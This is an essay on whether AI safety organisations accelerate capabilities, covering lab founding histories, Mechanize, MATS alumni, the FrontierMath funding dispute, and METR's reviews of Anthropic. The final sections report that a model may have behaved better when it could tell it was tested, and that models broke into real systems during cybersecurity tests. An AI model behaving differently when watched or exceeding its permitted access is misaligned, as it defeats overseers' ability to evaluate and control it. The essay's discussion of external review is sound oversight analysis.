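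The companies fund so much research that an outsider's contribution is usually a tiny fraction of the total. But a good idea is also worth more to them because they spend so much. If an idea from a group of four people had cut Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs by 1 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the company would have saved nearly $100 million.

Outsiders' ideas still have to compete with those of the company's own staff, which limits the harm more than the cost of training does. The groups most likely to produce competitive ideas are those working on what companies want most, such as cheaper training, more reliable agents and better ways to reward a model for good answers. A group that studies how to detect deception or erase a model's knowledge of pathogens has much less to offer them. The kind of work an organisation does is therefore a better guide than its size to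 how likely it is to advance capabilities by accident.

### When AI systems do the research

AI systems do a growing share of AI research, which could make outside ideas matter less. If a company's agents can produce and test thousands of ideas, they will soon find most of what a small group might publish. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests the pace of research inside at least one company has already changed a lot.

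The same agents could also make outside ideas easier to exploit. Many published ideas are never used because nobody has time to try them, and three years passed between H3 and the first Nemotron 3 models. A company can now tell its agents to read every new interpretability paper and test whatever looks useful.

Whether agents increase the total head start a company gets from outside research depends on how many more ideas it adopts and how much less time each one saves. Suppose a company used to adopt one in a hundred outside ideas, a year after publication, and would have needed two years to find it alone. A hundred papers then gave the company one idea a year early. If agents cut the time to adopt an idea to two months and the time to discover it independently to six, each adopted idea saves only four months, so the total head start grows only if the company adopts more than three ideas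 in every hundred. A shortage of computing power for experiments could keep the number below that, although it would also make the company value outside ideas that had already been tested.

Organisations that automate safety research risk advancing capabilities more directly. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Ryan Kidd of MATS says much of the field's money and staff now support a strategy of building AI systems that speed up alignment research more than capabilities research. If the strategy works, these systems could do decades of technical work in a much shorter time. But an agent that can plan an interpretability experiment, write the code and analyse the results can do the same for an experiment on faster training. Small start-ups such as Coordinal Research and Lyra Research have set out to build this kind of automation. Limiting who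 can use their tools, as Thibodeau planned to do at Coordinal, would reduce the risk more than withholding the papers the tools produce.

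## How often do safety organisations and their people end up building more capable AI?

Some people who start in AI safety later build more capable AI on purpose. Their organisation may change course, or they may leave to start or join an AI company. When Catalyze Impact announced its incubator, a commenter wrote that all the leading AI labs seemed to have come from "attempts to found AI safety orgs", and asked how the incubator would avoid starting another such lab.

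A second commenter thought this was untrue, because Anthropic had been "explicitly a scaling lab" from the beginning, meaning that it planned to make models more capable by making them bigger, and DeepMind did not look like an attempt to found a safety organisation either. This commenter accepted that safety was a motive at all the leading companies, but thought their people had known they would also be building the most advanced models. Bos answered the first commenter with her plans for selecting founders and writing charters. Those plans would do little about founders who believe that building powerful AI is the way to make it safe.

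### What DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic set out to do

The companies' early statements mostly support the second commenter. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence and followed the early online arguments about its dangers. But DeepMind described its mission as solving intelligence rather than preventing harm. Demis Hassabis, another founder, has said that it might be best to stop improving the systems as superintelligence approached, and to analyse them in minute detail. In a 2022 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander guessed that DeepMind had hoped to gather the best researchers under safety-conscious leaders, who could check everything without racing anybody.

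When OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, it warned of how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly" and said its goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity. Alexander pointed out that OpenAI could hardly claim to be preventing a race, since its creation had probably started one with DeepMind.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the main funder of AI safety, gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation expected the partnership to do more good than the money. It knew it was paying for influence over an AI developer, so the grant is not an example of a safety organisation changing its purpose after taking a funder's money.

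Anthropic fits the first commenter's description best. Its founders, several of whom had worked on safety at OpenAI, left after a dispute with management. Alexander said that they presented Anthropic as even more safety-conscious than OpenAI, and that most of the $580 million it raised in 2022 came from effective altruists and from rationalists, an overlapping community interested in clear reasoning. About $500 million came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. However, some of Anthropic's founders had worked out scaling laws in 2019, while still at OpenAI, and they meant to build large models.

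In all three cases, fear of AI helped persuade people to build it, though none is clearly a safety organisation that abandoned its purpose. Ben's Bites' *A deep dive into the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI, and Anthropic* relays a New York Times summary of the same history, in which the people most afraid of AI "decided they should be the ones to build it". The pattern continued in 2024, when OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. One of Ryan Kidd's readers warned would-be founders against this idea of a frontier company "except actually good, this time".

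When Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace explained why they were closing their Berkeley office, they wrote that the safety community had probably had a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines" through these companies. They were quite uncertain, but thought they would feel better about a world without any of the three. Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023) quoted the passage and agreed that the community's influence had been remarkable, but did not share their regret.

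The community's ties to the companies may also have made it slow to object. *What just happened?*, an essay on how "alignment research" came to boost capabilities at the three companies, includes its author's admission of having once voted down a critical post, probably out of fear that the alignment community would alienate OpenAI. In 2022 Alexander gave good reasons for staying friendly. The companies paid for safety teams and gave them access to the latest models, and open hostility might have put off AI researchers the field hoped to recruit.

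### Mechanize and Calaveras

Mechanize is a more recent case, though its founders did not present it as a safety project. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett had all worked at Epoch AI before they started the company in 2025. People in AI safety often count Epoch as part of their field. For example, *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay by a Coefficient Giving staff member, lists it among organisations doing technical or policy work on AI safety.

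Besiroglu said Mechanize's goal was to "fully automate work", according to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*. The company started with software, and sells RL environments in which an AI agent has to add a feature to a program, deploy an application or fix unfamiliar code. In May 2026 it released a test that gives an agent 24 hours to write a working emulator of the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console, from scratch.

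Leong, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, called Mechanize's decision to start with software engineering "even more irresponsible than we previously thought". AI that can write software might speed up the development of better AI. A defender of the plan replied that runaway improvement of this kind was unlikely, and that automating programming matters mostly because programmers earn a large and growing share of white-collar wages. If Mechanize's founders also believe this, they disagree with their former colleagues about what is dangerous and have not knowingly chosen to do something dangerous.

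Screening founders for good intentions probably would not have prevented this, because Epoch's researchers had studied AI progress for years and some of them reached an unpopular conclusion. One member of the effective altruism community did not consider their actions a betrayal, and described their earlier relationship with the community as a fair trade between people whose values partly overlapped. Others were unhappy that Epoch had publicly wished the founders well, and suspected that Mechanize would use evaluations developed at Epoch.

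Mechanize raised $9.1 million in April 2026 at a valuation of $500 million, according to 智东西's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026). By August, Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion. Under the proposed terms, Mechanize would continue as a company and keep its technology, while Google would get non-exclusive use of it and hire some of the staff to evaluate and develop models. *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) reported that Mechanize had about 35 people, so the price would be over $40 million per person. Google had completed its hiring deal by 12 September, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), and Besiroglu had been at Google DeepMind since August.

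The price is evidence against the idea that a small group can add almost nothing to what the big companies are doing. Kidd had argued that a safety start-up would struggle to do much net harm, but he wondered whether Mechanize might be an exception. He named another possible exception, Calaveras, which he described as a second start-up from the AI safety field that sells data for reinforcement learning. He gave no other details about its founders or its work.

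### Two companies against 150 organisations

Kidd mentioned the two companies in November 2025, in the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, as the only such start-ups he knew of that had come out of AI safety. He compared them with about 150 organisations that promoted AI safety, although he was sure there were other start-ups that worked against it. Habryka was not reassured, because selling RL environments had only recently become very profitable and he would not have expected many such start-ups yet. He offered to bet that there would be many more within one to two years.

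A year later, Habryka's point about profits looks sound. Deeptune, which simulates the daily work of accountants and customer-support staff, raised $43 million in March 2026 (Fortune, 2026). In October, Plato raised $16 million to build simulated jobs for AI agents, and its investors included Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). But neither company is known to have grown out of AI safety, and nobody seems to have counted how many of the newer companies selling such simulations did. Habryka's bet also had up to a year left to run.

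*Introducing 11 new AI safety organizations* describes the first organisations from Catalyze's incubator. Judging by their descriptions, none of the eleven set out to train frontier models or sell RL environments, though this is a small sample. One had an aim much wider than safety. It wanted to bring "the Industrial Revolution to science", starting by automating alignment research.

Even an accurate count would be weak evidence of whether founding all these organisations had been a good idea, because their effects can differ so much in size. Suppose that each of Kidd's 150 safety organisations does 1 unit of good. If the two exceptions do 10 units of harm each, the total is 130 units of good, but if they do 100 units each, the total is 50 units of harm. The total becomes negative once each exception does more than 75 units of harm.

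A company as influential as OpenAI could matter far more than that. Suppose one such company does 1,000 units of harm. Starting a new safety organisation is then worthwhile only if its chance of becoming another OpenAI is below about 1 in 1,000. Kidd's list of 152 is much too short to show whether the chance is that low. A list of that length would contain no such company 86 per cent of the time if the true chance were 1 in 1,000, and 47 per cent of the time if it were 1 in 200. At 1 in 200, each new organisation would do about 4 units of net harm on average.

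The benefits may be just as uneven. One organisation that found a dependable way to align powerful AI could make up for several OpenAIs, so the same reasoning can also favour founding more organisations. The decision depends on the size of the possible harms and benefits as well as the failure rate of 2 in 150.

The choice of 1,000 units also obscures the hardest question, what would have happened without the company. Alexander gave an example with invented dates, in which OpenAI might build superintelligence in 2040 or, if it held back, Facebook might build it in 2044. He thought OpenAI would probably at least try whatever alignment methods existed by then, while Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, had called warnings about extinction irresponsible. A four-year delay might therefore not be worth having Facebook build it instead. But Alexander added that the real dates might be 2030 and 2060,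 and thirty extra years could transform alignment research.

People who blame the safety field for the three companies also have to decide which other effects to attribute to it. One person who blamed the field in this way, in a 2026 discussion of programmes that recruit and train safety researchers, thought such efforts had probably done much more harm than good so far. Another replied that anyone who counts the costs this broadly must count the benefits broadly too, including a long public record of taking the danger seriously and a body of ideas that people now use to try to make sense of AI. The second person still found it "pretty plausible" that the overall effect had been strongly negative.

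### Where people trained in AI safety go to work

Far more people take a job in capabilities research than found a company. One of Kidd's readers spent much of 2018 to 2020 helping MIRI recruit at workshops. This reader's most obvious effect on anyone was persuading a participant, who had seemed quite uninterested, to work on AI safety. A few months later the participant left a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI, and was still doing so in 2025.

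The reader called this "paradoxical impact" and thought the workshops had probably done good overall. But a recruiter who changes someone's career in one conversation knows little about that person and has almost no control over what happens next. This matters more for training programmes that have more influence on careers.

MATS has published more about its alumni than most programmes, although its figures don't all measure the same thing:

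| Figures | Working on safety | Working on capabilities | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier alumni survey | 49% in jobs or internships, 29% doing independent research | 1.4% | 56 to 1 |
| Kidd's estimate, late 2025 | 80% | About 2%, at frontier AI companies only | 40 to 1 |
| MATS career data, cited in 2026 | Not given | Not given | 8 to 1 |

The last ratio came from a comment by someone at MATS, who said it covered alumni employed in each kind of role. If about 80 per cent of alumni still worked on safety, the ratio would mean roughly 10 per cent worked on capabilities. That is five times Kidd's estimate, probably in part because his excluded people working on capabilities outside the frontier companies.

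Some of these people would have worked on capabilities anyway. MATS wrote in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* that most of its participants were already graduate students in fields such as machine learning and mathematics, and only 10 per cent were undergraduates. It also paid much less than an industry internship, which should put off people who mainly want an AI career.

However, "working on safety" includes some jobs that critics would not call safety work. By Kidd's figures, about 22 per cent of all alumni worked on safety at for-profit companies. The reader who had recruited for MIRI said they would be very alarmed by this in Kidd's position. Kidd thought these jobs did good on balance, but acknowledged that OpenAI had not been a "pariah" in AI safety when MIRI ran its workshops, and that some companies his alumni were joining might become pariahs later.

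### Why the ratio doesn't settle the question

A commenter who did not write as a representative of MATS defended programmes like it with made-up numbers. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a ratio of 10 to 1. If a programme sends 500 people into each kind of work, the totals become 10,500 and 1,500, a ratio of 7 to 1. Even a programme that loses half its graduates to capabilities research would therefore improve the ratio, and the commenter thought half was a very pessimistic estimate for MATS.

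This test is weak because nearly any programme passes it. If a programme trained 1,000 people and 900 of them went into capabilities research, the ratio would still improve slightly, from 10 to 9.9.

To see what the ratio leaves out, suppose that 10,000 capabilities researchers would take ten years to build dangerously powerful AI, and that more researchers would shorten this in proportion:

| Programme's graduates | Years until dangerous AI | Safety work done by then (person-years) |
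|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 10,000 |
| 500 to safety, 500 to capabilities | 9.5 | 14,300 |
| 100 to safety, 900 to capabilities | 9.2 | 10,100 |

With an even split, the world gets 43 per cent more safety work but loses nearly six months. That is a good trade if safety research mainly needs more people working in parallel, but a worse one if each result has to build on the last, or if governments need the time to pass laws and train inspectors. With the programme that sends 900 people into capabilities research, the world gets 1 per cent more safety work and loses ten months, which is a poor trade on almost any view.

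MATS's ratio of 8 to 1 is far better than either example's. In a 2023 statement, MATS judged that one additional typical safety researcher was worth 5 to 10 additional typical capabilities researchers, because most capabilities researchers worked on things like image generation and safety research had more easy problems left. The person who gave the 8-to-1 figure in 2026 thought the number was now closer to 100, though 10 wasn't "crazy". On either estimate, the alumni in safety jobs easily make up for the others.

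But these estimates compare typical researchers, and a recruit who improves training at a frontier company may do far more to advance AI than one who works on image generation. Another commenter in the 2026 discussion wanted to also count some alignment research as capabilities work, if it makes current models more reliable and useful but will fail on much more powerful ones. Part of MATS's own output would then count as capabilities work, though a survey of job titles can't show how much.

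A headcount also gives a founder the same weight as a junior employee. Kidd estimates that about 10 per cent of MATS alumni have founded something. Besiroglu, Erdil and Barnett would not have visibly changed the results of a career survey of a field of more than a thousand people, but the company they started was worth half a billion dollars within about a year.

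## Do separate organisations obstruct each other or correct each other?

Organisations that share a cause often quarrel. For example, some people in the field objected when Epoch AI publicly wished Mechanize's founders well. Such organisations also compete for staff and grants and give governments opposite advice. They may duplicate one another's work, and the public may blame all of them for what one did.

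The essay *Hot take*, written soon after several safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024, calls the AI safety movement far too sectarian. It argues that people keep splitting off to protect the purity of their views, and that each split leaves them with less money, computing power and standing. It claims that no plan for alignment will work unless OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic carries it out. It predicted that METR would turn out to have done little or nothing to reduce catastrophic risk. A DeepMind employee replied that METR had influenced them, and another commenter pointed out that the head of an outside regulator can shape a company's conduct more directly than a middling executive inside it. The essay also predicted that Anthropic would lose relevance, which was plainly wrong.

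Contradictory advice is easier to find. In October 2026 somebody leaked an AI bill that Anthropic had drafted for the US Congress, where members were already considering the FRONTIER Act. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) described the draft as stronger than that act in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Legislators who wanted to reduce the risks of AI therefore had two bills to choose from, and supporters of both said they shared that goal. Merging the independent groups would not have settled this argument, because the other side was a company. The groups' criticism also had some effect. Anthropic admitted that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety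 backlash* (October 2026).

### Conjecture's public campaign

Conjecture, the alignment company with the strict secrecy policy, stated its opinion of the AI companies openly. It believed that the danger was extreme and that ordinary improvements to current methods would not remove it. An affiliated group ran advertisements against safety efforts it considered too timid.

One critic accused Conjecture of acting for everyone on a minority opinion. The critic thought most safety researchers were less pessimistic and were making progress by cooperating with AI companies on work such as supervising very capable models and setting rules tied to evaluation results. If Conjecture's hostility made that cooperation harder, all of them would bear the consequences of its judgement. Citing the unilateralist's curse, the critic argued that a minority should not take a step whose worst outcomes look disproportionately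 bad to most reasonable people. The critic also expected an adversarial attitude to damage Conjecture's own thinking, and asked it to test its pessimism and talk often to people who disagreed.

Conjecture is pessimistic about current methods. If those methods can't work, the majority's politeness is dangerous, because friendly cooperation mostly reassures governments and the public while the companies carry on. A critic of Conjecture accepted that some adversarial communication was necessary to make the disagreement clear.

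The unilateralist's curse describes the damage to cooperation better than it describes the advertisements. A company that stops trusting outsiders may shut out even those that treated it politely, whereas a public campaign achieves little unless it persuades others.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours each. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024, and many people assumed that no AI company would see the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI presented its o3 model and said it had solved just over 25 per cent of them. Earlier models had solved less than 2 per cent. In a new version of its paper released the same day, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support.

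*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* is a complaint by a contractor who had worked on the benchmark. Epoch had made contributors sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to email the problems, but many did not know who was paying. The contractor thought contributors should have known, before agreeing to the work, that it might help make AI more capable.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director and later a founder of Mechanize, apologised in the same discussion. He said the contract had stopped Epoch from revealing the source of the money and OpenAI's access to the data, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had made only a verbal agreement not to train on the problems.

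Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still completing. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the score, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. The statement was also more critical of Epoch than Besiroglu's apology, conceding that the agreement had never prevented Epoch from telling contributors that some AI company was the sponsor.

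OpenAI employees had publicly described FrontierMath as "strongly held out", meaning kept apart from training. Fortune asked OpenAI whether it had nevertheless used its access to the benchmark while training o3, but the company had not replied by publication, according to Meyer (2025) in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*.

Some critics thought a promise not to train on the problems was not enough, because a company that holds the answers can still test hundreds of small experimental models and keep whatever raises the score. One participant still guessed that informing the world about AI's progress did more good than this did harm, but agreed that Epoch had been wrong to hide the arrangement.

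In April 2025 Epoch published its own test of o3, a model from its sponsor OpenAI. The model scored lower than OpenAI had stated, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reported. BusinessGhana put the new score at about 10 per cent, but Epoch had tested a different version of the model, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI had cheated. After an outsider's complaint, Epoch also changed its own conduct and now promises to disclose all industry sponsorship and access to data.

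### A threat attributed to an activist

Late in 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of an alleged threat by an activist. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reported that the person was said to be a senior member of Stop AI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence. Stop AI and PauseAI, which wants to halt development of more powerful AI, both condemned violence of any kind in statements. PauseAI also forbids its members to do anything illegal.

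The researcher Anton Leicht had already argued that a popular movement would expose reasonable safety organisations to "association with perceived crackpot protesters". Cathy Rogers, who studies social movements at Social Change Lab, told Transformer that a radical minority can help or hurt a movement. Insulate Britain blocked major roads and was unpopular, but her organisation credits it with drawing attention to home insulation, after which more moderate groups won policy changes. She warned that violence can bring down a movement.

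Because the organisations were separate, PauseAI could truthfully say that it had nothing to do with the alleged threat, whereas a single national movement would have had to answer for one of its members. But many people who hear about "AI safety activists" can't tell the groups apart. A merger would not have made the individual easier to control, and Transformer expected a broader movement to have less control over what individuals do in its name.

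### When one funder decides

If AI safety organisations rarely disagree, it may be because none of them can risk disagreeing with the main funder. There seems to be no reliable figure for the share of all AI safety funding that comes from a single source, but some organisations disclose their own funding. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more. Those with stated amounts total about $50.1 million since 2022, of which Coefficient Giving gave $47.8 million, or 96 per cent. The next largest donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gave $646,000.

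That share excludes small gifts and Epoch's paid work for companies and governments, and Epoch may be unusual. But Coefficient Giving also made the large grants to Redwood Research and Resolution. If its staff misjudge a line of research, several organisations may drop that work at the same time, even though each has its own director and board.

Suppose that a funder wrongly rejects 30 per cent of good proposals. If it is the only funder, those projects never start. Four such funders judging independently would all reject the same good proposal less than 1 per cent of the time, but they would also let more bad proposals through. If each accepts 10 per cent of harmful proposals, the chance that at least one of the four accepts a particular one is 34 per cent. Having more funders is therefore clearly better where a bad grant only wastes money, but the benefit is more doubtful where the project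 could do serious harm.

The four donors would have to think differently from one another, as well as have separate funds. Donors who rely on the same advisers will tend to reject the same proposals, just as organisations with shared assumptions make correlated errors.

### Forethought on one project or several

Forethought asked whether Western countries should merge their AGI projects, which is a similar choice on a far larger scale. Its best guess was that merging would probably do more harm than good, though it stressed how uncertain this was.

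It expected a single Western project to reduce racing between Western developers, but perhaps not by much, because teams inside one project can also compete and regulation could slow several projects down. Competition sometimes improves safety too, because developers examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. The effect on the race with China was unclear. Pooling Western computing power might lengthen America's lead and give it time to slow down later, but bureaucracy might cancel the gain, and China might respond by merging its own projects.

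Forethought worried most about concentration of power. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing at a single project, and the project would be closer to the government. That would make it easier for a small group to seize lasting control. The project's designers could add checks and balances, but the project might ignore them once it was powerful enough, whereas a policy change wouldn't remove a competitor.

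A merged project could spend more on security than any single developer, but if it grew big enough, it might still have more weak points than several small projects.

Only part of this applies to small research bodies:

| Issue | One AGI project instead of several | One safety research body instead of many |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | Somewhat less between Western developers, unclear with China | Less hurry to publish first or win a grant, though teams would still compete |
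| Power | Far more concentrated, with a greater risk of a coup | No army or superintelligence, but control over which research and criticism continue |
| Security | More resources, but a stronger motive for attackers | Enough money for a security team, but more secrets in one place |

The argument about exposing wrongdoing carries over best. Staff at a merged safety institute would struggle to find another job in the field after criticising it, even though the institute could not seize a country. The arguments about China and military power hardly carry over. Forethought also thought that the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement mattered more than the choice between them, which is at least as plausible for research institutes.

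Aaron Scher's urn argument treats every extra AGI project as another chance of disaster. One of the people who had worked on the essay replied that one responsible project could also rescue the rest, by sharing a solution to alignment, proving that normal training produces AI that seeks power, or showing that safe development can be profitable. Scher gave these a 75, 30 and 20 per cent chance respectively of making a meaningful difference if they happened, but he doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to competitors. A nonprofit has less reason to keep a solution to itself, so the reply is stronger when applied to safety organisations than to the companies it was about.

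### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose a company's safety report contains a serious flaw and any one reviewer has a 60 per cent chance of noticing it. A single reviewer misses it 40 per cent of the time, but three working independently all miss it only about 6 per cent of the time (0.4³).

Now suppose the reviewers use the same methods and all miss the same 30 per cent of flaws. Each still catches 60 per cent of all flaws, by being better at spotting the rest. Together the three catch only about 70 per cent, so the second and third reviewers add 10 percentage points, instead of the 34 they added when they were independent. The variety that Fox and colleagues wanted for their London office therefore matters as much as the number of groups.

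Epoch AI's reviews of its FrontierMath problems missed many errors. Expert mathematicians had checked every problem, and Epoch reported that second reviews of a random sample found errors in roughly 1 in 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that a new version, released in June 2026, addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. The earlier reviewers may have shared blind spots, and most other mathematicians could not point out mistakes because the problems were secret.

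Extra reviewers help a company catch flaws because one warning is enough. If two reviewers miss a flaw and a third reports it, the company can still fix it. Extra reviewers don't protect against damage that any one organisation can do alone, because if one evaluator leaks a file, the others can't undo the leak by behaving well.

A reviewer with access to secrets may catch a flaw but may also leak information, so both calculations apply. Suppose that one report in five has a serious flaw, and that each reviewer has a 2 per cent chance of leaking something harmful. Going from one independent reviewer to three cuts the chance of an unnoticed flaw from 8 to 1.3 per cent, but raises the chance of a leak from 2 to 5.9 per cent. The extra reviewers are worth having unless a leak does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as an unnoticed flaw. If the reviewers shared the blind spots described above,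 adding more of them would reduce the chance of an unnoticed flaw by much less, but would increase the risk of a leak by the same amount.

All this assumes that reviewers can only warn. A company can look into a mistaken warning and carry on, but if every reviewer had a veto, each extra reviewer would make it harder to publish a sound report.

### What outsiders found at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic in 2026 are the best recent evidence that outside groups find mistakes. In March, METR (2026) examined the company's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work or acting on aims of its own. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought several steps in the argument were weak. The model might have behaved better in Anthropic's tests because it could tell they were tests, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed.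 Anthropic revised the argument within three weeks.

In May METR (2026) was more critical of a report on the risk that the same model could automate research and development. METR found that Anthropic's survey of how people used the model had too small a sample and too crude a set of questions to be very informative about the risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests. It expected Anthropic to correct the public version.

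The October review assessed a later report on whether Anthropic's models might pursue the wrong goals in high-stakes situations. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe in July had probably been low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. Safety that depends on a model's weakness disappears as models improve, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. In turn, Anthropic's comments led METR to improve part of its method.

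In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk had been low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing its expectations of future models rather than observations of current ones.

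In these four reviews, METR corrected Anthropic's reasoning but never overturned its main conclusion. The corrections could matter more for the next model than for the one under review. In March and May, METR also drew some confidence from Opus 4.6's public use without a disaster, but nobody has that evidence before a release, when a warning would be most useful.

Sometimes an outside organisation helps uncover accidents just by asking to see a developer's records. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. In August, while gathering transcripts that METR had requested, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched roughly 481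 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. All four incidents happened in tests built by another outside organisation, a partner of Anthropic, where a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet.

Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the law would not let an accountant with such ties audit a company. Gyges also argues that METR is too small for the job and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors answer to the state.

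METR's criticisms in October and November, which came after Gyges wrote, make it harder to dismiss METR as a friendly reviewer. They don't address the point about authority, though, because METR can embarrass Anthropic but can't make it delay a model.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes a problem that would remain even if evaluators had legal powers. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. Evaluators therefore have to rely heavily on judgement, and she argues that nobody can develop good safety standards from judgements whose basis is hidden. METR could catch the miscounted survey answer because it had seen the survey, but when METR is the only outsider who has seen the evidence, nobody else can catch a similar mistake by METR.
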